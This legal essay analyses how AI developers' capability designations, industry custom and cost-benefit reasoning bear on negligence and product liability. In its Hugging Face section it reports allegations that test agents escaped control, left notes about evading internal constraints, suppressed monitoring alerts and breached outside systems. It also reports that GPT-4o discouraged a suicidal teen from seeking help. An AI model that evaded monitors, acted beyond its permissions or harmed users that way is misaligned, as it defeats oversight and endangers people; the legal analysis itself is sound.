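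Businesses that build A's model into their own products have a better claim. Suppose a company uses the model in a research assistant for students and leaves out some of A's filters. The company needs to know that A added those filters to keep the model from helping people make weapons, and a long system card on A's website may not be enough warning if the sales documents call the filters optional. A's duty to warn may also continue after release. If A's tests in April had made it more confident that the model could help a novice make a weapon, a jury could find that a reasonable developer would have told its customers, whom it could easily contact through their accounts.

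Courts do not require a warning about every possible danger. In *Finn v. G. D. Searle* (1984), a prescription drug case, the California Supreme Court thought that one isolated report of a possible side effect might not require a warning, and that the strength of the evidence should influence both whether to warn and how. A developer that designates a model after months of testing usually has more evidence than one isolated report. Even if the developer gives a warning, that does not excuse a dangerous design if the developer could reasonably have made the product safer.

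### Punitive damages

Punitive damages punish the defendant, while compensatory damages cover the victim's loss. To get punitive damages in California, a plaintiff must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the ordinary civil one. Malice includes "despicable conduct" by someone who consciously disregards other people's safety. Florida also requires clear and convincing evidence, and allows punitive damages for intentional misconduct or gross negligence. It defines gross negligence as conduct so reckless that it amounts to conscious disregard of life or safety.

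If the defendant is a company, California also requires that an officer, director or managing agent took part in the wrongdoing, approved it or knew about it in advance. Plaintiffs often struggle to prove what senior people knew. A designation makes this easier, because a developer's leadership usually reviews the test results and approves the designation.

In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank could rupture in a rear-end collision. The trial judge had already reduced the award from the jury's $125 million. Ford's own crash tests had revealed the problem, and its managers had decided against inexpensive fixes. A developer would be in a similar position if its leadership designated a model High, refused to pay for the safeguards and released it anyway.

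Developer A did the opposite by adding safeguards on the day of the designation. It would also cite the *Johnson & Johnson Talcum Powder Cases* (2019), in which a woman with ovarian cancer sued over baby powder. An international agency had classified this use of talc as possibly carcinogenic, and the company knew of studies that suggested a link. But a California appeals court rejected punitive damages because scientists still disagreed about whether talc caused the disease. A "cannot rule out" designation expresses a similar degree of doubt. To overcome this argument, the victims would need worse evidence from A's internal records, such as proof that an executive removed a filter after staff told him that attackers were getting through.

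Public statements can also help a plaintiff early in a case. A private plaintiff in a Florida state court may not claim punitive damages until the judge has seen evidence that reasonably supports them, and a developer's designation is already public. In its June complaint, the Florida Attorney General's office used OpenAI's public statements differently, alleging them on personal knowledge and everything else on "information and belief". According to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*, the state claims both negligence and gross negligence, and alleges that the defendants pursued the AI race "despite knowing the danger of ChatGPT".

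### Whether "cannot rule out" is knowledge

The best argument for calling it knowledge is that negligence law is concerned with risks. A did not know whether its model could help a novice make a weapon, but it knew there was a chance, and it thought the chance serious enough to justify expensive safeguards. In *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* (1966), a ship's crew spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour and it caught fire, which most people had thought nearly impossible. The Privy Council in London, which then heard some Australian appeals, held the ship's operators liable because a competent engineer would have realised there was a small but real risk, and the operators had no good reason to ignore it.

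The best argument against treating "we cannot rule it out" as proof that a developer knew of a risk is that a company that had run no tests could truthfully write the same sentence. The statement describes only the limits of the evidence, so courts that treated it as knowledge would be using a company's ignorance as proof against it. A developer would add that scientists almost never rule anything out entirely.

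I find the first argument stronger on foreseeability, and the second stronger when a statute requires the defendant to have acted knowingly.

Foreseeability requires only awareness of a real risk, and developer A's safeguards are good evidence that it thought the risk was real. But under the US Model Penal Code, which has influenced many criminal statutes, a person knows a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it exists. A statement that A "cannot rule out" a capability falls short of that, so on its own it is closer to evidence of suspicion than of knowledge.

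When a developer says it cannot rule out a dangerous capability, the test results behind that statement can affect how strongly it shows that the developer knew of the risk. OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out a High cyber capability in GPT-5.3-Codex, but the model had passed every threshold OpenAI had set. A plaintiff could reasonably argue that OpenAI thought the capability probable. The same words would be much weaker evidence if a developer used them because it ran out of time to finish its tests. A developer that refused to finish them would also face a legal risk. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that the law treats defendants as knowing a fact if they believe it is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it.

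### What Developer B should have known

Developer B made no designation, so its victims need other evidence that it knew of the danger or should have known. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court upheld a verdict for an insulation worker made ill by asbestos. The court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field, so they must keep up with research and test their own products. B would find it hard to claim that it missed a direct competitor's announcement, and even if it did miss it, an expert would have known about it.

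Courts sometimes go further and infer actual knowledge. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a case about lead paint in Californian homes, the appeals court accepted circumstantial evidence as proof that manufacturers had known of the hazard. That evidence included what the paint industry generally knew at the time. A single designation by Developer A is weaker evidence than decades of medical literature on lead. It would be stronger if several developers had designated comparable models by the time Developer B released its own.

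B's better defence is that A's announcement was about A's model. American courts face a similar problem when a plaintiff offers evidence of accidents involving other products. They require the products and circumstances to be substantially similar, but are less strict when the evidence is offered only to prove that the defendant had notice. The victims would therefore compare the models' public test scores, the tools each could use and the help each gave on laboratory questions. If B's model matched A's on the same biology tests, A's doubts should have worried B. If B's model was much smaller, or B had removed most of the dangerous biology from its training data, B would have learned little about its own product from the announcement.

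B may also have run its own tests and found that its model fell well short of the danger level. These results are better evidence about B's model than anything A wrote, and a jury could reasonably accept them as the reason B did nothing. The victims would then challenge the tests by asking whether B had tested the version it released, switched off the model's refusals first, and given the testers enough time. A low score from a model that was refusing to answer proves little about what it could do for a persistent attacker.

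If B ran no tests between 1 March and 1 June, the victims can argue that A's announcement should have prompted B to test. They still have to show that testing would have revealed the danger, probably by having an expert run the tests on B's model now. If those tests don't reveal it, B's failure to test made no difference.

### The development-risk defence in Europe

In the European Union, a 1985 directive makes producers strictly liable for defective products, so a victim does not have to prove carelessness. A new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) replaces it and expressly covers software, including AI systems. The new directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If Developers A and B had released their models before then, the old directive would apply, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether it covers software.

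Under the new directive, B could try to use the development-risk defence. Article 11 exempts a producer that proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge. Because the test is objective, what B itself knew is irrelevant. If A had published enough for someone to discover the same defect in B's model, B would lose the defence even if nobody at B had read what A published.

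The leading case is *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-300/95), which the European Court of Justice decided in 1997. The European Commission argued that Britain's version of the defence depended only on what a producer of similar goods might be expected to discover. The court dismissed the complaint because the Commission had not shown that British judges would apply the wording too generously. But it explained that the test is the most advanced knowledge available, whatever the industry's usual practice, provided that knowledge was accessible when the producer put the product into circulation.

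Giuseppe Tesauro, the Advocate General who advised the court, gave the example of an academic in Manchuria who publishes research only in Chinese in a local journal. That research would not be accessible, because a European manufacturer could not be expected to find it. A system card in English on a competitor's website is much easier to find. Test results that A shared only with a government agency, or kept to itself, would not be accessible to B, so B's defence depends partly on how much A chooses to publish.

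B would argue that a "cannot rule out" designation expresses doubt about another product and adds nothing to scientific knowledge. Tesauro's opinion weakens this argument, because he thought even one isolated expert opinion that a product might be hazardous was enough to end the defence, though the court did not expressly adopt that view. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), the English High Court held that suppliers of blood infected with hepatitis C could not use the defence once they knew that some blood carried the virus, even if no test could identify the infected bags. An Amsterdam court had accepted the defence two years earlier for blood infected with HIV, so national courts may disagree about known but undetectable dangers. For AI, the most damaging part of a designation may be the description of the tests, because it shows B how to look for the same defect.

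Article 11 of the new directive also extends the relevant period. A producer must show that the defect was undiscoverable both when it released the product and while the product remained under its control. B still controls its model, which runs on B's own servers and which B can update at any time. The victims could therefore rely on A's designation even if A had published it in July, a month after B's release.

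A criminal's involvement does not reduce the producer's liability if a defect also caused the damage, but victims must still prove that the missing safeguards made the model defective. The directive lets only individuals claim compensation, for death, injury and damage to private property or data. A company could not claim under it if an AI agent broke into its servers.

Governments have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Germany's justice ministry published a draft in September 2025. France was about ten years late in doing this for the 1985 directive. If a country misses the deadline, a victim there cannot enforce the new directive directly against a developer, because directives bind governments. Finland and Luxembourg did not allow the development-risk defence at all under the 1985 directive, and the new one lets countries keep such rules.

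### The Hugging Face cases

The litigation over the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face raises the question of knowledge differently, because OpenAI's own agents, rather than an outside criminal, carried out the attack during a test. All the allegations below are untested, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that no court has ruled on whether OpenAI broke California law.

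Van der Merwe and colleagues described something similar two years earlier. In one of their hypothetical cases, researchers testing a model's capabilities prompt it to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. They thought the developer could be liable for not taking reasonable precautions. OpenAI called the real attack "unprecedented", but a plaintiff could use the article to argue that this general kind of event was foreseeable.

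On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts from other states wrote to Altman that OpenAI had been "on notice of the risks". They relied mostly on press reports about earlier warning signs. One report said an agent had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, about escaping OpenAI's internal constraints. Others described disconnected monitoring systems and employees who struggled to keep up with the volume of test data. The attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records and to stop tests that prompt models to carry out advanced attacks. Three weeks later, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena.

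The letter cites no capability designation, although OpenAI had designated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity five months before the attack. The designation would have been easier to prove than anonymous accounts in the press, but it would have shown only part of what the states need. It concerned an earlier model, and it covered what that model could do if asked, not whether it might attack a real company without being told to. The press reports are weaker evidence, but they bear more directly on the danger of an unprompted attack.

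Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes LASST's claim that OpenAI "knowingly and without permission" accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused someone to access them, which is an offence under California's computer crime law. LASST also relies on section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, in force since January, which stops a developer from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. The section still allows evidence about foreseeability, so what OpenAI knew beforehand matters.

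Proving that OpenAI acted "knowingly" may be the hardest part of LASST's case. The group argues that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were out of control (Atkins, 2026). Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* reports a further allegation that OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that restrict harmful cyber activity and then failed to supervise the agents carefully. A High designation would help to show that OpenAI knew what its models could do without those classifiers, but not that anyone there knew the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI can also explain why the classifiers were off, since a developer cannot measure a model's full capability while a filter is blocking it.

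LASST does not own the systems that the agents entered, and Hugging Face has not joined the suit. LASST is suing under the state's Unfair Competition Law, saying it had to divert staff and money to explain the attack to regulators and the public. According to ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*, the group wants a court order that would keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems and change the company's development practices. OpenAI spokesman Pusateri called the attack a serious incident and the lawsuit "completely without merit".

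California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI at the start of October and sued on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, and makes claims for unfair competition and public nuisance. The state alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models that it "knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

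In the complaint's opening paragraphs, the state describes models that can find new vulnerabilities and carry out cyberattacks on their own, but it does not cite a designation. The statements journalists have reported from the complaint are not designations either. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta noted that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. That shows the company knew of the general danger, but it is not evidence about the models in the July test, as a designation of those models would be.

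OpenAI allegedly told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than OpenAI has disclosed publicly. The figure does not mean 80 cyberattacks, and its value as proof of knowledge depends on when OpenAI discovered the incidents. An incident discovered before July would be strong evidence that OpenAI should have expected another, while one it found afterwards, when reviewing old records, shows only that its monitoring had been poor. The same goes for the allegation that an agent broke into an Australian government website in June. The state alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs before the attack, but a company that missed a sign was careless and did not necessarily know of the risk.

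Some of the other statements came too late to show what OpenAI knew in July. In September, OpenAI declared that Astra had reached its Critical threshold. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes two later statements. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and a month later it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. All three statements still help the state, because it wants an injunction and must persuade the judge that the danger continues.

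California does not have to prove knowledge for every claim. A business can break the Unfair Competition Law without intending to, but the court considers how wilful the misconduct was when it sets the penalty, which can reach $2,500 per violation for each defendant. Knowledge matters more to the nuisance claim, because the court in the lead paint case required proof that the manufacturers actually knew of the hazard when they promoted their paint. OpenAI will probably argue that the state must meet the same standard here.

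Pusateri told NPR that the state seemed to be picking on OpenAI for a problem that all the leading developers have found. This may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but it weakens any argument that the risk was unforeseeable, since OpenAI could have anticipated a problem that every major lab has identified. That inference would depend on when the labs identified it. OpenAI also denies obstructing the investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it has briefed the Attorney General's office several times and has found no other incident as severe.

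Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the suit could produce a fuller account of what happened through discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents. For OpenAI's cyber designations, those documents could include the test results and any probability estimates the company had when it wrote that it could not rule out a High capability.

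## Industry custom and the standard of care for competitors

Developer B could have known about the danger and still have acted reasonably, because the law does not expect anyone to remove every known risk. To prove breach, the victims of B's model must show that a reasonable developer in B's position would have added safeguards by 1 June. The obvious comparison is Developer A, which had added safeguards three months earlier.

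A's conduct is also easier to prove against B than A's written statements. A's March designation is hearsay if the victims offer it to show that models of this kind were dangerous. But switching on filters is conduct, so an engineer from A, or a customer whose requests the filters blocked, can describe it to the jury without a hearsay problem.

### The tugs without radios

American courts treat custom, meaning what firms in an industry generally do, as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive. The leading case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio, so the captains missed the forecast that would have sent them into harbour. Judge Learned Hand, writing for a federal appeals court in New York, found that only one company supplied its tugs with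 radios. He held the two tugs unseaworthy anyway, because a radio was cheap, reasonably reliable and a great protection. He wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, and that courts must decide for themselves what care requires. Unseaworthiness is a concept from maritime law, but later courts have applied his reasoning to negligence generally.

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* takes the same approach in section 13. Following a custom is evidence that a defendant was not negligent, and departing from one in a way that increases risk is evidence of negligence, but neither is conclusive.

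Custom can help either side. If most firms take a precaution, it is evidently affordable, and a firm that omits it probably could have learned about it. If hardly any firm takes it, there may be a good reason that an outsider would miss, but firms may also neglect a precaution because the people it protects are not their customers. Richard Epstein, a law professor, has criticised Hand's decision and argued that courts should defer to custom where the parties chose to deal with each other. That argument gives B little help, since a weapon's victims never chose to deal with an AI developer.

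In *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, Hurwitz and Lu (2026) reviewed 107 cases involving industry standards for products such as ladders, forklifts and cars. They found that courts almost never treat compliance as conclusive and rarely treat noncompliance as enough by itself. They describe the sample as incomplete and drafted parts of the article with ChatGPT, so the article is better evidence of the general pattern than of any one case.

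Medicine has traditionally been the exception. A doctor usually meets the standard of care by doing what competent doctors do, and a patient needs an expert witness to show that the doctor did something else. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington's Supreme Court did not defer to the profession's custom. It held two eye doctors negligent for not testing a woman in her thirties for glaucoma, although the profession did not routinely test people under 40 because the disease was so rare among them. The test was simple, inexpensive and harmless. The state's legislature passed a law the following year intended to undo the decision, but a number of other states have since moved towards asking what a reasonable doctor would do.

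An AI developer might want the same deference that doctors receive, since jurors know no more about classifiers than about surgery. Hurwitz and Lu note that the medical rule mostly protects professions that license and discipline their own members, and the people who build AI models need no licence. A negligent surgeon can lose the right to practise as well as be sued, but no licensing body can bar a negligent machine-learning engineer from working. The distinction is less clear when medical device companies send representatives into operating theatres to advise surgeons. Courts have had trouble deciding which standard applies to these representatives, who are unlicensed but know the device better than the surgeon does. A developer's engineers are in a similar position, but few judges would let four or five competing companies define reasonable care for themselves.

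### Whether a few firms can have a custom

In *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), a tenant was badly cut when his glass bathtub door shattered, and he offered evidence that landlords had for years been replacing such doors with safety glass. New York's highest court held that a custom must be fairly well defined, and common enough in the same business that the defendant either knew of it or was careless not to, but it need not be universal.

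B would know about any practice of its direct competitors, so the dispute would be over whether the practice is general and well defined. Whether it is general depends on which companies count as the industry. Anthropic and OpenAI designate their models. Google reported in August 2025 that one of its Gemini models had reached an early-warning level, which it sets below its threshold for help with weapons. These three companies are a large part of the industry if it means those training the most advanced models, but a small minority if it covers every company that releases a capable model, including the Chinese developers and others that let anyone download their models. Each side will hire an expert to argue for the definition that favours it.

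The developers' different thresholds make it harder to say what the custom is. The biology definitions are closer than their labels suggest, since OpenAI's High level and Anthropic's CB-1 both concern meaningful help to a novice trying to make a known weapon. In cybersecurity, however, OpenAI chose its own benchmarks and passing scores, and a competitor could reasonably have chosen others. A plaintiff will therefore do better to describe the custom loosely, as testing before release whether models can help with weapons and adding filters when the results are worrying. The competitor will answer that a custom loose enough to cover every developer is too vague for a court to find a breach.

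It also matters which practice the plaintiff relies on. With a dozen frameworks published, a plaintiff can reasonably argue that publishing one was customary. But neither publishing a framework nor designating a model High stops anyone from making a weapon, and under section 13, a departure from custom counts against a defendant only if it increases risk. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a patient sued an unlicensed practitioner who had injured her, and New York's highest court held that the missing licence was not itself evidence of careless treatment. B's failure to make a designation is similar. The victims need to show that B omitted a precaution that would have protected them, such as tests that would have revealed the danger or filters that would have blocked the attackers' requests.

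A custom of adding particular safeguards would help the victims more. Anthropic and OpenAI both run classifiers that block help with biological weapons. If Google and one or two others did the same by 1 June, the victims could describe a specific precaution that B's closest competitors all took. Classifiers that developers add in the autumn would not help to prove a custom in June. In *Fillingane v. Siemens* (2002), Mississippi's Supreme Court held that an engineering standard published in 1975 could not by itself prove what the industry widely knew in 1974.

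Lawyers who write about AI disagree about how much weight such a custom deserves. Van der Merwe and colleagues think courts will generally treat a failure to follow safety customs as "strongly probative" of negligence. Hurwitz and Lu are more doubtful because custom is valuable when it reflects what an industry has learned over time, often from accidents, and AI developers have had little time to learn. They point out that governments and companies are writing AI standards unusually early. Courts came to rely heavily on carmakers' and railways' standards only after decades of crashes.

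Their doubt seems right when a defendant relies on a custom. If every developer uses the same untested filter, its wide use gives a jury very little evidence of whether it works. The doubt has less force when a plaintiff offers the practice to show that a precaution was available, because a precaution can be available as soon as one company adopts it.

Van der Merwe and colleagues add that many leading researchers have close professional and social ties to the developers. A plaintiff may therefore struggle to find an expert on industry practice who neither has worked for one of the companies nor hopes to.

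In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan, one of van der Merwe's co-authors, defends negligence as the main basis for suing AI developers. He would let a plaintiff reach the jury without further evidence of breach when a model behaves much as a person committing a crime would. This would avoid the argument about custom in some cases, such as the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents acted on their own. It would probably help B's victims less, because criminals misused B's model, and the question is whether B should have stopped the model from cooperating with them.

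### When only one developer takes the precaution

B's victims can prove negligence without showing an industry custom. In *The T.J. Hooper*, one company had radios on its tugs while most of the industry did not, and Judge Hand thought that company was right and "the others too slack". A's filters show that a developer could build them, run them at an acceptable cost and still sell its model. B will find it hard to argue that such filters were impossible when A had them three months earlier.

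This evidence is useful because courts give little weight to experts who simply prefer more safety. In *Howard v. Omni Hotels* (2012), a California appeals court rejected the claim of a guest who had slipped in a hotel bathtub, partly because his expert offered only a personal opinion that the industry's standard was too low. An expert who can say that A used the safeguards, and explain how well they worked, has a firmer basis for an opinion.

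Courts are also more willing to admit later evidence when it concerns feasibility. In *Sappington v. Skyjack* (2008), a federal appeals court allowed an expert to rely on a safety standard published after the manufacturer had made the machine, because the standard supported his view that a more stable design had been possible. So B's victims might be able to use evidence of safeguards that other developers adopted in the autumn, if they offer it only to show what B could have built in June. Safeguards that B itself later added raise different problems.

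California also admits evidence of industry custom for a limited purpose in strict product liability claims. These claims would apply to an AI model only if a court accepted that the model is a product. In *Kim v. Toyota* (2018), a driver lost control of a pickup truck that lacked electronic stability control, and Toyota told the jury that no competitor included it as standard on such trucks. The California Supreme Court held that what competitors do can be relevant to whether a safer design was feasible and what it would have cost. A manufacturer cannot use this evidence simply to argue that it was as careful as everyone else.

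Showing that a precaution was feasible is not enough to establish breach. The victims also have to show that it was worth its cost. Airlines could fit every seat with a parachute, for example, but nobody thinks they are negligent for not doing so.

### What the safeguards would have cost and saved

Judge Hand suggested a way to make that comparison in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore. Under his test, a defendant is negligent if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Lawyers call this the Hand formula, and in practice they compare the burden with how much the precaution would have reduced the expected loss.

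Suppose that A's safeguards would have cost B $20 million and cut the chance of a $10 billion harm from 0.5% to 0.2%. The US Department of Transportation values a life at roughly $13 million when it assesses safety rules, so $10 billion corresponds to about 750 deaths. The reduction of 0.3 percentage points would have lowered the expected harm by $30 million, which is more than the safeguards would have cost, so leaving them out looks negligent.

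Those figures apply only if B's model could help a novice make a weapon. If the chance of that is only 30%, the expected saving falls to $9 million, and B had good reason not to spend the money on safeguards. The safeguards pay for themselves only if the chance is at least two in three.

This is a serious problem for anyone relying on a precautionary designation, because the developer may have thought the chance was only one in ten. At that probability, the safeguards would save $3 million, so A's designation would not show that B should have spent $20 million on them, or even that A had to. A may have been more careful than the law requires.

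The answer can reverse again if the possible harm is larger. A biological attack that spread widely could do far more than $10 billion of damage, and the table gives the expected saving from the same safeguards if the loss were ten times larger.

| Chance that the model has the capability | Saving if the harm is $10 billion | Saving if the harm is $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $30 million | $300 million |
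| 67% | $20 million | $200 million |
| 30% | $9 million | $90 million |
| 10% | $3 million | $30 million |

Safeguards costing $20 million are worth buying to prevent a $100 billion harm, even if the chance is one in ten. A developer that honestly cannot rule out the capability might therefore be negligent if it did nothing. Precautionary designations make the most sense for harms on this scale, which are also the harms the frameworks are meant to cover with them.

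B could also have paid for a test. If the chance of a positive result was 30% and the harm $10 billion, a perfectly reliable test would have shown B whether to buy the safeguards. B's expected spending on them would have been $6 million, which is 30% of $20 million, and it would have avoided the full $9 million of expected harm. Testing was therefore worth up to $3 million to B. If a good evaluation cost $1 million, B was careless to skip it, even though releasing the model without safeguards was not careless given what B knew. To recover damages, the victims would still need to show that the test would have come back positive.

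Nobody can measure a change of 0.3 percentage points in the chance of an attack that has never happened, so the formula is less exact than it looks. The two sides' experts would produce very different figures. They would also disagree about the burden of the safeguards, which includes both the money B would have spent and the effect on vaccine researchers and biology students whose legitimate questions the filters would block.

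The law uses the estimate that a reasonable developer would have made, which may differ from B's own. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that the companies most eager to release a model tend to be the ones that judge it safest, whether or not they have good reasons. If B thought the chance was 30% when its competitors, looking at similar results, thought it was 70%, the victims can argue that B was careless to be so optimistic. Designations by several developers would support that argument better than a single designation, particularly if the developers explained how confident they were.

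Juries are not usually asked to apply the Hand formula, which appears more often in judges' opinions and law school classes. In California, the judge tells jurors that negligence is a failure to use reasonable care, and that they should consider what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same situation. If the parties have offered evidence of custom, the judge adds that custom is only one factor, that following it does not excuse unreasonable conduct, and that jurors should consider whether the custom itself is reasonable. Florida's standard instruction also refers to a reasonably careful person.

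B's lawyers would therefore hesitate to show a jury a calculation in which the company saves $11 million by accepting a small chance of mass death. In experiments the economist W. Kip Viscusi published in 2000, mock jurors punished a company more severely if it had analysed costs and benefits before deciding against a safety improvement. B would do better to explain why it thought its model did not need the safeguards.

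### Developer B's replies

B's strongest reply is again that its model was different. Courts ask whether a standard applies to the defendant and to the danger in question. In *Almonte v. Averna* (2015), a federal judge in New York barred an expert from relying on workplace safety rules written for employers in a case against a manufacturer, but let him rely on an engineering standard. A designed its framework for its own models and customers. If B sold its model only to accountants, it could fairly argue that A's practice was weak evidence of what B should have done. As with notice, the reply is weaker if the two models have similar test scores.

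Suppose instead that B had published the model's weights, so that anyone could run the model on their own computers. A's filters run on A's servers, and B could not have forced people who downloaded the model to use such filters. B would argue that its real peers are other developers that publish weights, whose custom is to release models without them. But Hand's point about a whole calling applies to that group as well. The victims would also say that B could have removed dangerous biology from the training data, or kept the weights private until it had finished testing. Since nobody can recall published weights, a reasonable developer might need to be more confident about safety before releasing them. B could reply that the attackers would otherwise have used another open model, so its decision made no difference to the victims. That is an argument about causation, and it would depend on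 how capable the other open models were in June.

B might have used different safeguards that worked equally well. Section 13 covers departures from custom that increase risk, so B does not have to copy A's classifiers if it can protect people another way, for example by verifying who its customers are and training the model to refuse. B will need evidence that these measures worked. If testers paid to attack the model got past B's refusals in an afternoon, while A's filters withstood attacks for weeks, the jury can conclude that the two companies' safeguards were not equivalent.

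Finally, B can question A's motives. By announcing that its model is dangerously capable, A also advertises how capable the model is, and A may hope that regulators will impose rules that smaller competitors cannot afford. Hurwitz and Lu observe that standards can coordinate competitors' conduct and stifle rival technologies. Courts examine who wrote a standard. In *Fayerweather v. Menard* (2003), a Wisconsin appeals court noted concerns that the committee behind one voluntary standard might not have represented a broad cross-section of the industry, and a group of two or three AI companies represents an even narrower one.

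The victims' best answer is that, although an announcement may be marketing, A also pays for the computing power to run filters, which annoy some of its customers. This suggests that A took the risk seriously. B can cross-examine A's witnesses about their motives, and the jury will decide how much weight to give A's example. A judge is unlikely to exclude the evidence just because A stood to gain as a competitor.

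### Designations in the developer's defence

A developer can also use its designations to show that it was careful. Hurwitz and Lu expect disputes about AI to turn partly on whether a company had a defensible safety process, and think its documented internal process may be the most concrete standard a court sees. Developer A can show that it tested its model before release, applied a preset threshold, and added safeguards the same day. It will need the people who ran the tests to testify, since it cannot offer its own announcement as proof.

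A finding that a model fell below a threshold can help the developer in the same way, by explaining why it did not add safeguards. If someone had used GPT-5.2-Codex in a serious attack, OpenAI could have shown that it measured the danger, found that the model fell short of High, and followed a rule it had written beforehand. The plaintiff would point out that the successor model, which got the extra safeguards, scored only three points higher on the consistency benchmark. A jury might accept that every threshold has to be set somewhere, or might think that a careful company would not have relied on so small a gap. A developer that departs from its own rules loses most of this defence.

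Evidence that a company followed a recognised standard can be admitted at trial without persuading the jury. *Benavides v. Tesla* concerned a fatal crash involving Tesla's driver-assistance software. Tesla wanted to cite an engineering classification under which the driver had to supervise the system at all times. According to Hurwitz and Lu, the judge denied the plaintiffs' request to exclude it. In August 2025, the jury still ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million.

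The evidence may do more to prevent punitive damages. In *Hernandez v. Crown Equipment* (2015), a federal judge in Georgia dismissed a claim for punitive damages against a forklift manufacturer whose product had complied with the applicable standards. A company that follows a serious industry standard is hard to portray as consciously indifferent to safety, even if the standard turns out to be too weak. Developer A could make this argument with some confidence, but B could not, because it had A's example and ignored it. Some courts have allowed a company's failure to adopt safety guidance it knew about to count in favour of punitive damages.

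OpenAI has already relied on its own testing in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit filed in San Francisco in August 2025 by the parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16. *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* describes chat logs in which GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, discouraged him from seeking mental health help and offered to help him write a suicide note. Much of the answer OpenAI filed that November concerns causation. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reported OpenAI's claims that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he'd had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. On the question of care, OpenAI stated that GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health testing before release.

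OpenAI had also published a safety scorecard for GPT-4o under its framework. According to OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* (2025), its scorecards record a model's capability level and the risk that remains after safeguards. The scorecard would be a weak defence in this case because it did not measure how the model responds to a suicidal teenager. It covered cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the model's ability to act autonomously. Persuasion is the closest category, and it was the only one that OpenAI rated medium instead of low, so the scorecard might help the Raines more than OpenAI. The mental health tests are much better evidence of care, provided that they covered long conversations with a vulnerable user and that OpenAI allowed enough time for them. Florida alleges in its own case that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's testing.

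How much the testing helps OpenAI also depends on the claim. In their *First Amended Complaint*, the parents allege negligence and strict product liability, both for the model's design and for a failure to warn. Careful testing directly answers the negligence claims. In a strict liability claim over the design, the jury decides whether the product was defective, and it can be defective even if the company was careful.

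Courts may not answer these questions soon, because developers can avoid a ruling by settling. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed the main claims to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, another suit over a teenager's death. Hurwitz and Lu cite reports from January 2026 that the parties had reached a settlement through mediation, before any appeals court had considered what care a chatbot developer owes.

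## Breaking one's own published framework, in tort and before regulators

A developer that followed its framework can offer it as proof of care, so its opponents will look for the parts it did not follow. Suppose Developer A's framework promised two safeguards for any model it designated High in biology: filters that block dangerous answers, and identity checks on customers who want help with advanced laboratory work. A switched on the filters on 1 March. Its identity checks were still unfinished on 1 September, when the attackers used an account they had opened under a false name. The victims can show that A broke its own rule. In an ordinary negligence case, that breach is only useful evidence, but under several recent statutes it is a violation of law.

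### Company rules in a negligence case

Most American courts would let the jury see the framework but would not treat it as the standard of care that A owed. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a woman slipped on a puddle at an Indiana store, and the jury saw parts of Wal-Mart's employee manuals. The trial judge told jurors that a breach of the manuals tended to show the degree of care that Wal-Mart recognised as ordinary. Indiana's Supreme Court agreed that the manuals were proper evidence but ordered a new trial, because the judge had invited the jury to measure Wal-Mart against the company's own opinion of what care required. Negligence law uses an objective standard, which does not depend on how strict a company's rules are or whether it has any.

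The court also worried that a company would have less reason to write a demanding manual if every precaution it chose to take beyond what the law requires became a legal duty.

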